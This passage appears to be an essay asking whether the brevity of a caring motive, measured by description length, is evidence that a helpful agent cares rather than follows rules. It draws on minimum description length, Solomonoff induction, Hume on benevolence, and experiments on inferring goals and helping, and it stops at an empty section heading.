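# Simplicity and Compression as Evidence That a Helpful Agent Cares Rather Than Follows Rules

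## Two explanations of helpful conduct and how their lengths are compared

An agent that treats people well may do so because it wants them to fare well, or because it follows instructions that happen to produce kind behaviour. Both explanations often fit the conduct an observer can see. When two theories fit equally well, scientists and philosophers commonly prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have made this principle exact by defining the simpler theory as the one that takes fewer symbols to state. This definition seems to favour care, since "make her life go well" is short and a rulebook covering all of life is long, but it is much less clear that the difference in length is evidence about the agent.

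Suppose an assistant, either a person or a program, has worked for two years for Ruth, a retired teacher who lives alone. It reminds her to take her tablets. It told her plainly that an investment her nephew recommended was bad, but kept quiet about the surprise party her friends were planning. When her speech slurred one morning, it called an ambulance without asking her. When her sister died, it left her alone for a week, though in other weeks it had pressed her to go out.

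One explanation is that the assistant has a caring motive, an objective whose value to the agent rises and falls with how well another's life goes, as the agent understands it. The definition includes the agent's understanding because an assistant with false beliefs about medicine can care about Ruth and still harm her. Whether caring also requires feeling is a separate question. The objective doesn't mention tablets or parties. The assistant works those out from its world model, its internal representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. The rival explanation is that the assistant has a rule set, instructions that link kinds of situation to actions without referring to an overall aim. Such a set can include "If her speech slurs, call an ambulance" but not "Do whatever is best for Ruth", because allowing the second instruction would make the two explanations the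 same.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about chimpanzees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on Ockham's razor, describes experiments in which people took food away whenever they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it. The chimpanzees began to reach in ways the experimenters could not see. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see. Others replied that the animals had only learned how to respond to the experimenters' behaviour. Both camps appealed to simplicity. The sceptics said that everyone already agrees that chimpanzees can represent behaviour, so no further ability is needed to explain the results. Their opponents answered that the sceptics needed a different ad hoc explanation for each experiment, while a single hypothesis about mind reading explained them all.

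Which theory is simpler depends on what one counts, since one process may be more complicated than each of the several it replaces. The philosopher Elliott Sober found the same problem in the debate over whether people are purely selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, he noted that egoism needs fewer kinds of ultimate desire but more beliefs about causes. Counting motives or rules will not settle such a dispute, but description length offers a common unit for adding everything up.

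### Agreement over the observed cases and over all cases

Two explanations are behaviourally equivalent over a range of situations if they produce the same actions in all of them. The range may be the few hundred situations that Ruth's assistant has met, or every situation it could meet. Equivalence over the second range is a much stronger condition.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven binary digits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs. If an observer knows the right answer for 64 of them, 2^64 functions, or about 2 × 10^19, agree with everything the observer knows, but only one of those is also right about the other 64 inputs.

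Two programs that compute the same function on all 128 inputs can differ only in length and in how they work inside. For example, one could be a table with 128 entries and the other the instruction "return the first digit".

Either case could apply to Ruth's assistant. A rule set written to fit the last two years may include the instruction "recommend what the doctor recommends", which will lead to a different action than care would when the doctor is wrong. Someone who waits long enough, or arranges a test, can find out which explanation predicts better. But we can also imagine a rule set so complete that it yields the caring action in every possible situation. Then no conduct, past or future, can help us choose between the explanations, and the only remaining question is what mechanism produces the conduct. An argument from simplicity would be used to predict new actions in the first case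 and to identify a hidden mechanism in the second.

### Description length

The description length of something is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to describe it in a fixed language. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three 10,000-bit sequences. The first repeats 0001, and a single line of code can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no evident order. A code that exploits the imbalance can shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits, but no program is likely to do much better.

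There are 2^n binary sequences of length n but far fewer short descriptions, so at most a fraction 2^−k of the sequences can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, so if somebody compresses a record that much, coincidence is a poor explanation. This argument holds only if the description language was chosen before anyone saw the record. Afterwards, as Grünwald remarks, one can always design a code that writes the whole sequence as "1".

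Records of conduct resemble the lopsided sequence, with a pattern and departures from it. The standard treatment therefore splits the description in two. Let H be a hypothesis and D the data. The two-part code has total length

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. The minimum description length principle (MDL) is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. In curve fitting, a straight line is short to state but may leave a long list of errors to record, while a curve with enough coefficients passes through every point and leaves no errors, at the price of the coefficients. The best total usually lies in between. With Ruth's assistant, "it aims at her welfare" leaves its lapses unexplained, such as the morning it forgot the tablets, and each lapse adds bits to L(D|H).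 A rule set can absorb every lapse as one more rule, and then the same bits turn up in L(H). A full count for a helper would also have to charge for spelling out what welfare is.

Lengths turn into probabilities by way of a fact about codes. In a usable code no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader knows where each one stops. Grünwald gives the example of three symbols with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. Assign each symbol the probability 2^−(length) and the three receive 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to one. For every such code these numbers sum to one or less, and conversely, for every probability distribution there is a code that matches it, apart from rounding. Hence

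length = −log2(probability).

An event of probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, an event of probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and a certain event takes none. Code lengths can likewise be converted into probabilities, and this correspondence does not favour any particular code. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that "simple" is relative to a choice of description lengths just as "probable" is relative to a choice of distribution.

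Suppose each hypothesis H starts with probability 2^−L(H), so that each extra bit of length halves its probability. This is called a simplicity prior. Bayes' rule makes the probability of H after seeing the data D proportional to P(H) × P(D|H), and taking −log2 of that product gives L(H) + L(D|H). Under this prior, the hypothesis with the shortest total length is therefore the most probable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the caring motive takes 30 bits to state and the rule set takes 40. The prior odds are then 2^−30 to 2^−40, or 1,024 to 1 in favour of care. If both hypotheses predicted every observed action with certainty, the odds would stay at 1,024 to 1. If instead the rule set correctly predicted the action with certainty on ten occasions when the caring hypothesis gave it only an even chance, each occasion would halve the odds, leaving them at 1 to 1. The prior odds depend heavily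 on how each hypothesis is worded, because ten bits is barely more than one typed character. A difference of a hundred bits, about a dozen characters, would give odds above 10^30 to 1.

### Programs as descriptions

English is too loose a language for such sums. Kolmogorov complexity replaces it with a programming language and takes the shortest program available:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x,

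where U is a universal machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. A variant, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, also set out, measures only the extra bits that a system needs if it already holds some relevant information. No program can compute K for every x. Any figure that someone offers for the complexity of a motive is in practice an upper bound, the length of the best description found so far.

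Solomonoff's prior extends the idea from one shortest program to all of them. In the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, the probability of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x.

We can read 2^−(length of p) as the chance of writing p by tossing a coin for each digit. To find the probability that a given digit comes next, we divide the M of the string with that digit added by the M of the string so far. If we wrote out the record of Ruth's assistant as a string, every program that reproduces it would contribute to the forecast, including both the caring programs and the rulebooks. Longer programs would have less weight, but they would still count as long as they fit the record.

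Ray Solomonoff, a former student of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, published this theory in 1964 for use in inductive inference. Andrey Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin did so at about the same time. Chris Wallace and a colleague introduced the minimum message length principle, a close relative of MDL, in 1968 without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Jorma Rissanen, who knew Kolmogorov's paper, started MDL in 1978 as a practical method for statisticians.

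### Changing the language

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in B turns it into a program in A, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. Swapping A and B in the argument proves the other half.

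However, the constant can be large. An interpreter for a practical language takes at least thousands of bits, whereas ten bits decided the example above. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance, since such a machine would need the string built into it. They propose to admit only "natural" machines, those for which a short interpreter exists on an agreed reference machine, but concede that nobody has agreed on one.

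Sterkenburg is more concerned about the constant because its importance depends on whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. If two machines are fixed and the sequence then grows, the two complexities per digit converge. But for a sequence that is already fixed, machines can be chosen to make the two complexities differ by any amount. A motive looks more like the latter case because it is one finite object that does not grow.

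*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) points out that Bayesian updating eventually overrides differences between priors that come only from the choice of language. This helps when a rule set has agreed with care so far but will diverge later, though Grünwald warns that with small samples the choice may still depend on arbitrary details of syntax. If two explanations are equivalent in all possible situations, however, they give every record the same probability, so updating never changes their odds, and any initial advantage from the choice of language remains.

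### Three claims about simplicity

People who appeal to Occam's razor tend to conflate three claims that each need their own support: that shorter theories are more useful, that they are more probable, and that learning systems find shorter solutions.

The claim about usefulness is the most modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the methodological principle that it is rational to adopt the simpler theory as a working theory. Grünwald interprets MDL this way and says it is a mistake to think it assumes that simple models are more likely to be true. Suppose the true law is an exponential curve with noise, and a statistician considers only polynomials. Every candidate is false, but a low-degree polynomial will still predict better from a small sample than a high-degree one that has fitted the noise. As data accumulate, MDL will select higher-degree polynomials. Similarly,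 a neighbour who wants to predict what Ruth's assistant will do next week may do well to treat it as caring, without any opinion on what goes on inside it.

The claim that the assistant probably does care is stronger, because it requires simplicity to be a reason for belief. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is such a reason, and that this is an ultimate principle we know a priori. Harold Jeffreys gave each physical law a prior probability of 2^−k, where k increases with the complexity of the equation. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". The usual reply is to make the hypotheses mutually exclusive. The definition of a rule set given above does this for rules and care, because it excludes an overall aim.

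Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory does not prove that short hypotheses deserve more credence. One can prove that a Solomonoff predictor's forecasts converge on the right ones for any computable source of data. But they converge because the predictor gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in its class, and the short ones need not get the most. This seems to me the decisive reason not to treat the weighting 2^−length as mathematically established. It is an assumption, and a person may reasonably start from another.

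Experiments can test the claim about learning systems. Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of a small neural network at random 100 million times and recorded which function of seven binary digits it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, which they estimated with a standard compression method. They then weakened this bias towards simple functions by widening the spread of the starting parameters, and trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. On the other 64, the version with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple. Both did badly when the target was very complex. In this small setting, at least, the network has an inductive bias towards simple functions, meaning that it tends to learn them rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This bias accounts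 for much of its success.

A result of this kind could support a claim about probability without any general principle that the world is simple. If the process that produced Ruth's assistant tends to yield short solutions, then a short motive is more probable in that assistant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober defends parsimony in this local way, holding that its legitimacy always depends on background facts about the subject. But Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the function, which is the whole pattern of inputs and outputs. A caring motive and a rule set that agree in every possible situation compute the same function, so they receive the same score even if the rule set is much longer.

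## The case that caring is the better-supported explanation

Philosophers used simplicity to argue that kindness is real long before anyone measured the length of a description in bits. In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume attacked the view that all kindness is self-interest. In the cruder form of that view, people fake benevolence to put others off their guard. Hume gave more attention to a subtler form, which he associated with Epicurus and Hobbes. In this form, people sincerely believe they care about their friends but, without realizing it, always seek their own gratification.

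Hume thought the "simplest and most obvious cause" of a passion is "probably the true one", though he accepted that in physics the true cause often turns out to be hidden. He argued that subtle reasoning doesn't stir strong feeling and leaves a mind busy with it little room for passion, so a long chain of calculation is too weak to cause something like grief. He compared such explanations to supposing that the works of a watch could move a loaded wagon.

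He chose examples that self-interest explains poorly. A man who grieves for his patron may really miss the patronage, even if he thinks his grief is generous, but that doesn't explain why a man would grieve for a friend who depended on him. A mother ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. Animals are kind to one another and to people, and nobody suspects them of refined calculation. An egoist can perhaps find a hidden benefit in each of these cases, but it will be a different benefit every time.

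Hume also argued that a desire has to exist before anyone can enjoy satisfying it. Eating gives pleasure because we are hungry first, and praise gives none to a person without vanity. So if helping a friend gratifies someone, the natural explanation is that they already wanted the friend to do well. Everyone accepts that people directly desire food, fame and revenge, so a direct desire for another person's good would not be a new kind of desire. Hume concluded that the hypothesis of a separate benevolence "has really more simplicity in it" than the hypothesis that reduces benevolence to self-love.

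In the same appendix, Hume wrote that every attempt to reduce benevolence to self-love had failed, and he blamed the attempts on "that love of simplicity, which has been the source of much false reasoning". He could still appeal to simplicity within a few pages of this warning because the egoists counted motives, of which their theory needs only one, while he counted the steps between the motive and the act, as Sober later did when he noted that egoism needs more beliefs about causes. According to *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020), Hume himself had once used sometimes convoluted associations of ideas to explain unselfish tendencies, and he could drop them after rejecting egoism, a change that Joseph Butler's arguments at least cemented.

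Hume was arguing against explanations based on selfish motives, not rules, so only part of his argument applies here. His point about passion and calculation doesn't apply to machines, since a program can work through ten thousand rules without tiring. But his objection to an explanation that needs a new story for every kindness still holds, and description length gives us a way to measure that fault in explanations of both people and programs.

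### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They call a system a device when we describe it by a direct link from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by the function it optimises and work out its actions from that. A rule set is the first kind of description and a caring motive is the second, though so is any other goal.

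Some of their examples need no calculation. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The goal description is much shorter for the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. But the network only reacts to the current position, which shows a limit of the method: a short description in terms of a goal can fit a system that does no planning.

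For the general case, let x be the inputs that a system received and y the actions it took. Orseau and colleagues combine all the candidate devices into one weighted average, called a mixture:

M_d(y|x) = the sum of w_d × d(y|x) over every device d,

where d(y|x) is the probability of those actions if the system is device d, and w_d is the prior weight of that device. The weights add up to one. They build a second mixture for agents:

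M_g(y|x) = the sum of w_u × π_u(y|x) over every goal u.

Here π_u is the conduct of a roughly rational agent with goal u. Such an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε, so it doesn't assume in advance how competent the agent is. If the two mixtures start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

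P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Each mixture divides its probability among all its members, so a family that can fit almost anything assigns little probability to any one record.

The experimenters tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left and right in a small walled grid with four coloured balloons, and they chose its path. In this test, a device responds to what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, which gives 4^24, or about 3 × 10^14, different devices. There are only four agents, one for each balloon, and the program first works out the best moves from every cell for each agent.

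Orseau and colleagues report description lengths in nats, which use the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path took 18.16 nats to describe as a device and 11.31 as an agent. The difference of 6.85 nats corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of the agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description took 18.01 nats and the agent description 37.48, which corresponds to odds of more than 200 million to 1 in favour of the device. Listing the 25 moves with no theory takes 25 × ln 4, or 34.7 nats, which is shorter than the agent description, so attributing goals to the triangle explained nothing about the circling.

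The circles took little information for the device to record because the same contexts kept recurring. On the first visit to a context, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle repeats its first move on every later visit, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, so each repetition takes less information to record than the one before.

Two further runs involved imperfect conduct. In one, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent description was still shorter, at 72.04 nats to the device description's 83.53, which favors it by nearly 100,000 to 1. A helper can therefore waste a lot of effort and still be easier to describe by its goal. In the other run, the triangle made 100 random moves. Both descriptions were slightly longer than a plain list, and the device description was modestly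 favored, with a probability of 0.92.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. When the triangle set off for one balloon and changed course for another, describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal took 92.14 nats, while describing it as a device took 64.49. Once Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals occasionally, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description fell to 30.30 nats, less than half the length of the device description. Similarly, somebody who assumed that Ruth's assistant could care only about Ruth might mistake it for a rule-follower when it switched to looking after her sister.

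The agents in this test had a large advantage because they had a map of the grid and the ability to plan, with no penalty for either, while the devices could see only one cell ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the prior also penalises devices for computing time, but doesn't penalise agents for planning, nearly everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest penalising the length of the goal twice to correct for this.

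They also point out that a universal language, which admits every computable device, includes a program made up of a planner and a goal. Like the interpreter in the invariance theorem, the planner adds a fixed number of bits, so describing an agent as a device takes at most that many more bits than describing it by its goal. This limit doesn't help the rule set, which by definition has no overall aim for a planner to serve, but it means that care can have a large advantage only over rules that do no planning.

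Later researchers have taken up the idea without settling it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes the proposal as the view that an agent's behaviour can be compressed with respect to an objective, and raises two difficulties. If a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress. The method also looks only at what a system does, whereas the paper's own test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds. Their own measure is a ratio that compares how likely a pattern of behaviour is when it comes from pursuing a randomly chosen reward well with how likely it is when behaviour is chosen at random. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025)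 questions the assumptions behind both behavioural tests for goals and tests that look inside a system.

### Helping as a reward that depends on another's reward

Reaching a balloon is an easy goal to state. Helping looks harder, because helpful acts need not resemble one another: one person pushes a friend forward, another clears the path, and a third gets out of the way. In 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, covered all of these with a single relation between two agents' rewards. If j is the helper and i the agent it may help, then

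R_j = ρ × E[R_i] − c,

where R_j is the helper's reward, E[R_i] is the reward that the helper expects i to get, and c is the cost of the helper's own action. The number ρ sets how much j "cares" about i relative to its own costs. If ρ is positive, j helps, and if it is negative, j hinders. The formula contains no list of helpful acts, since the helper works those out from what i wants and how the surroundings are arranged.

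This formula is close to the definition of a caring motive, but it treats whatever i is trying to get as good for i. If Ruth had wanted the investment her nephew recommended, a helper that only advanced her goals would have bought it for her. A motive aimed at how well her life goes would need a longer description.

To test the idea, Ullman and colleagues made 24 short animated scenarios set in a maze with a flower and a tree. A small agent wanted to reach one of the two, but about 40% of its moves failed. A large agent could push the small one around, and in half the scenarios it could also move a boulder. Twenty adults watched each scenario in full and in three shorter cuts, for 96 clips in all. After each clip, they said whether the large agent was trying to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent, or hinder it.

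The researchers compared these judgements with two models. The first infers agents' goals from their moves, on the assumption that agents plan sensibly, and uses the formula for helping and hindering. The second uses ten visual cues instead of planning, such as the distance between the two agents and whether it has just changed. The researchers fitted the weights of the cues to the viewers' own answers. The correlations with human judgement were as follows.

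| Judgement | Planning model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as against hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All goals, after the full video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cues did slightly better when the large agent simply wanted an object, because an agent that wants a flower moves towards it. They did much worse at telling help from hindrance. They also transferred badly: the cue model's correlation was only 0.42 when its weights were fitted to the scenarios without a boulder and tested on those with one, and 0.36 when the two sets were swapped. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the researchers also chose the range of some of the planning model's parameters to suit the clips, though that model had far less to adjust.

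An experiment from the year before shows more directly why cues fail. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum showed people two dots moving in a walled space and asked whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. In three of the layouts, the dots moved identically and only the position of the gap in the wall differed. People's answers changed with the gap's position, as the planning model predicted, while the cue model's prediction stayed the same. In another comparison, viewers were fairly sure that the red dot was approaching the green one if it had ignored an exit behind it, but unsure if there was no exit.

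The formula for helping misses some of what people count as help. In one scenario, the small agent was already at the entrance to the room with the flower when the large agent pushed it one step closer and then went to the tree. Viewers took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it wasn't, because the small agent was so close that the large one didn't need to push it. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others pursue goals they are very unlikely to reach, which the formula gives little reason to do. Changing the formula to cover such cases would make it longer.

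The shapes on the screen in these experiments cared about nothing, so a model that matches viewers' judgments can't be used to determine when an attribution of care is true. But the results do show that "it cares" is not too vague to predict anything. Combined with a planner and one number for the strength of concern, the hypothesis gives definite predictions that change in the right way when a wall or a boulder moves.

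It also leaves the evidence to determine whether the agent aims to help or harm. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that a policy that serves a goal as badly as possible can score just as high on its measure as one that serves it as well as possible. Similarly, an enemy who always did whatever was worst for Ruth would be as easy to describe as a friend who always did whatever was best for her.

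### A worked example

Suppose someone has watched a helper in 1,000 different situations, each with four possible actions. Naming one of four actions takes two bits, so a full table of the helper's actions takes 2,000 bits. This table is the crudest kind of rule set, with no errors and no generalisations.

Now suppose that the caring hypothesis picks out the right action 95% of the time, and that its errors fall evenly on the other three actions. Each action that it predicts correctly has a probability of 0.95 and takes 0.074 bits to record. Each of the others has a probability of 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, and takes 5.907 bits. The cost of the data is then

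950 × 0.074 + 50 × 5.907 ≈ 366 bits.

These 366 bits are the L(D|H) term of the two-part code, and the fifty lapses account for most of them. Caring gives a shorter total description than the table if stating the motive takes fewer than 2,000 − 366 = 1,634 bits, or about 200 typed characters.

A more plausible rival than the full table is a set of general rules, such as "recommend what the doctor recommends", that each cover many situations. Suppose that fifty such rules, at 20 bits each, have the same error rate as the caring hypothesis.

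| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Fifty general rules | 1,000 | 366 | 1,366 |
| Caring motive of length L | L | 366 | L + 366 |

Both explanations now need the same number of bits to encode the data, so caring is the shorter explanation only if the motive takes fewer than 1,000 bits. If the rules were right 98% of the time, encoding the data with them would take only 173 bits, and the threshold would fall further, to about 807 bits. The strength of the case for caring depends heavily on how good a set of rules the other side can produce.

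Accuracy matters for the caring hypothesis too. If it were right only 75% of the time, encoding the data would take about 1,208 bits, leaving 792 bits to describe the motive before the total matched the full table. The observer must also work out what a caring helper would do *before* looking at what the helper did. Anyone who decides afterwards that leaving Ruth alone for a week must have been best for her is copying the answer from the record, and those bits should be counted as part of the motive's description. The calculation also leaves out the medical and social knowledge needed to turn a motive into predictions, which is fair only if the helper has that knowledge anyway. Finally, the calculation compares caring only with rules, and a wish for approval might save just as many bits.

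### Why variety counts and repetition does not

For each new situation, the table has no entry, so each of the four actions has a probability of 1/4. The caring hypothesis gives one action a probability of 0.95. If the helper takes that action, the odds in favour of care rise by a factor of 0.95/0.25 = 3.8. If it takes any other, they fall by a factor of 15. If the helper takes the predicted action 95% of the time, the caring hypothesis gains an average of 1.634 bits per new situation. A caring motive of 500 bits would match the table after 306 situations and be 1,134 bits ahead after 1,000.

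A set of general rules grows more slowly, because one rule can cover twenty situations and only a new kind of situation calls for a new rule. If the next 1,000 situations are much like the first 1,000, the same fifty rules will cover them and the break-even point will stay at 1,000 bits. If they require fifty more rules, it will rise to 2,000. The caring hypothesis therefore gains support when conduct stays good in kinds of situations that the existing rules did not cover.

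Repeating the same kind of help does not make caring the more probable explanation. Ruth's assistant has reminded her to take her tablets on about 700 mornings, and one instruction covers all of them. Once the rule set contains that instruction, the next reminder is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds. The reminders do show that the assistant is reliable. But the ambulance, the silence about the party and the week after her sister's death are better evidence of its motives, because each would have needed its own rule.

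*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) illustrates this with experiments in which people predicted the choices of programmed players who divided payoffs between themselves and someone else. The paper models these predictions as Bayesian updating about how much weight a player gives to its own payoff and to the other person's. A choice between two identical divisions, three points each in both, doesn't change the model's estimates, because every motive makes either choice equally likely. Some choices between different divisions are nearly as uninformative. When one option gave the player four more points and the other person two more, the selfish player and the player that valued both payoffs equally always took it. Their choices differed when the player had to give up two points for the other person to gain four.

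Varied evidence also helps when someone applies an inferred motive to new circumstances. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long expected motives to transfer better than copied actions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's statement that the reward function, rather than the policy (the rule for what to do in each state), is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

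Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with a formula much like the one for helping. With two agents it reads

R_1 = r_1 + λ × r_2,

where r_1 and r_2 are what each agent wants for itself and λ is the first agent's level of altruism. An agent with λ = 1 gives the other's reward as much weight as its own, one with λ = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative λ is hostile. If we watch an agent with only one partner, different combinations of wants and altruism may explain its conduct equally well. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that, for idealised agents, seeing each of them in two sufficiently different groups is enough to fix its level of altruism exactly.

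The researchers then simulated a kitchen in which two of three chefs worked each shift, and all three were indifferent or slightly hostile to their colleagues. From 1,000 recorded runs, the program had to infer what the chefs wanted and then control a new partner at any chosen level of altruism, including levels that no chef had shown. The researchers measured how far the remaining chef's results were from what a partner with perfect knowledge would have produced, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The program that inferred motives had an error of 0.025, while one that copied the recorded behaviour had an error of 0.548.

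That comparison slightly favors the inferred motives, because a copy has no altruism setting to adjust. A fairer comparison is with the same method when all 1,000 runs came from one pair of chefs. Its error was then 0.330, thirteen times as large. A different method that also inferred rewards from a single pair had an error of 0.450, and when the researchers set its partner to be more altruistic, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse. All of these methods assumed that the chefs had motives of this form, so the experiment could not have found that they were following rules. But it does show that someone with the right kind of hypothesis and a lot of evidence from one arrangement can still infer the wrong motive.

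## The case that simplicity cannot decide between equivalent explanations

In the worked example, the full table lost to care partly because a table predicts nothing about situations that aren't in it. A rule set that yields the caring action in every possible situation doesn't have this weakness. Let C be the hypothesis that Ruth's assistant has a caring motive, and R the hypothesis that it has this complete rule set. If C and R give every action the same probability in every situation, no record of conduct can change their odds, and any preference for one of them comes entirely from the prior. Someone who began at 1,024 to 1 in favour of care, because the motive was ten bits shorter, would keep those odds whatever the assistant did, as would someone who began at 1,024 to 1 against.

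The objection applies only to evidence from conduct. If the assistant is a program, its code might well favour one hypothesis, since C and R differ about what goes on inside it. The two hypotheses must also match on mistakes, so R has to make the morning of the forgotten tablets exactly as probable as C does.

The sceptics in the chimpanzee debate faced a similar problem in practice. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that more experiments of the usual kind would not help. *Snipping or Editing?* describes their position as one where a sceptic can remove the mental step and keep the rules about behaviour. A caring assistant also has to connect Ruth's slurred speech to calling an ambulance, so a sceptic about her assistant can keep that connection and remove the care. The rule set is then the simpler explanation if we count the steps between perceiving and acting, even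 if it takes far more bits to write down.

### What could justify the prior

Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, asks why the simpler of two theories should be more plausible. In one example, two students looking out over a lake both think there is a sailboat with a red sail on the water. They may have been looking at the same thing or at two different things. A single boat is the simpler explanation, but it also makes the match between their thoughts more probable, and that is a good reason to prefer it.

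The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found another reason. He proved that, under fairly general assumptions, we can estimate how well a model will predict new data by

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Extra parameters lower the score because they tend to fit accidents in the old data.

Neither reason helps us choose between C and R, because they make the record equally probable and predict the same new data. Sober, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, concludes that the justification for preferring simpler theories when predictions differ does not apply when predictions are the same. He leaves open whether simplicity has some other justification in such cases.

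We would need evidence to assume from the start that shorter motives are more probable. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, considers a similar proposal, that we should presume an animal's mind to be of a lower order until evidence shows otherwise. He compares it to presuming that an unseen basket more probably holds no apples than exactly one, and more probably one than exactly two. That might be true of some baskets, but we would want statistics or a well-confirmed theory before believing it. For helpers, we would want to know how often they have one short motive and how often a long list of rules, and if we knew that, we would have little need for the argument from simplicity.

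Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" raises a further difficulty. In Sober's version, an object is "grue" if it is green and the time is before 2050, or blue and the time is later. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colors swapped. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and then blue". For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the second hypothesis is "all emeralds are grue", and the first becomes "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and then bleen". Which sentence is shorter depends on the vocabulary, as the invariance theorem allows. Rewording a hypothesis can't change its probability, so sentence length alone can't settle which hypothesis is more probable.

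The same trick works on Ruth's assistant. If "bookish" means "prescribed by the complete rulebook", then in a language that has this word but no word for welfare, "it does whatever is bookish" is short and the description of the caring motive is long. By assumption, the bookish action is also the caring action in every possible situation. If C and R differ only in which word they use, they are the same hypothesis and must have the same probability. But if they differ about the mechanism, the prior has to rest on what we know about each kind of mechanism, and sentence length is relevant only if it reflects that knowledge.

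In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks how you know that by "plus" you have always meant addition. Perhaps you meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If you have only ever added numbers below 57, your past answers fit both functions. Kripke thought that anyone who replies that addition is the simpler hypothesis has misunderstood the challenge. The sceptic doubts that there was any fact about which function you meant, and simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if we already understand what each one states.

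Kripke contrasted this with two theories about electrons that fit all the experiments. There is a fact about which theory is right. A being who could see electrons directly could settle it without appealing to simplicity, but we may have to rely on simplicity. Quus and addition give different answers to larger sums, so they are not equivalent in the strong sense. The lesson still applies to C and R, so before weighing them we have to say what would be different inside the assistant if one were true and the other false.

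### The Bayesian Occam factor

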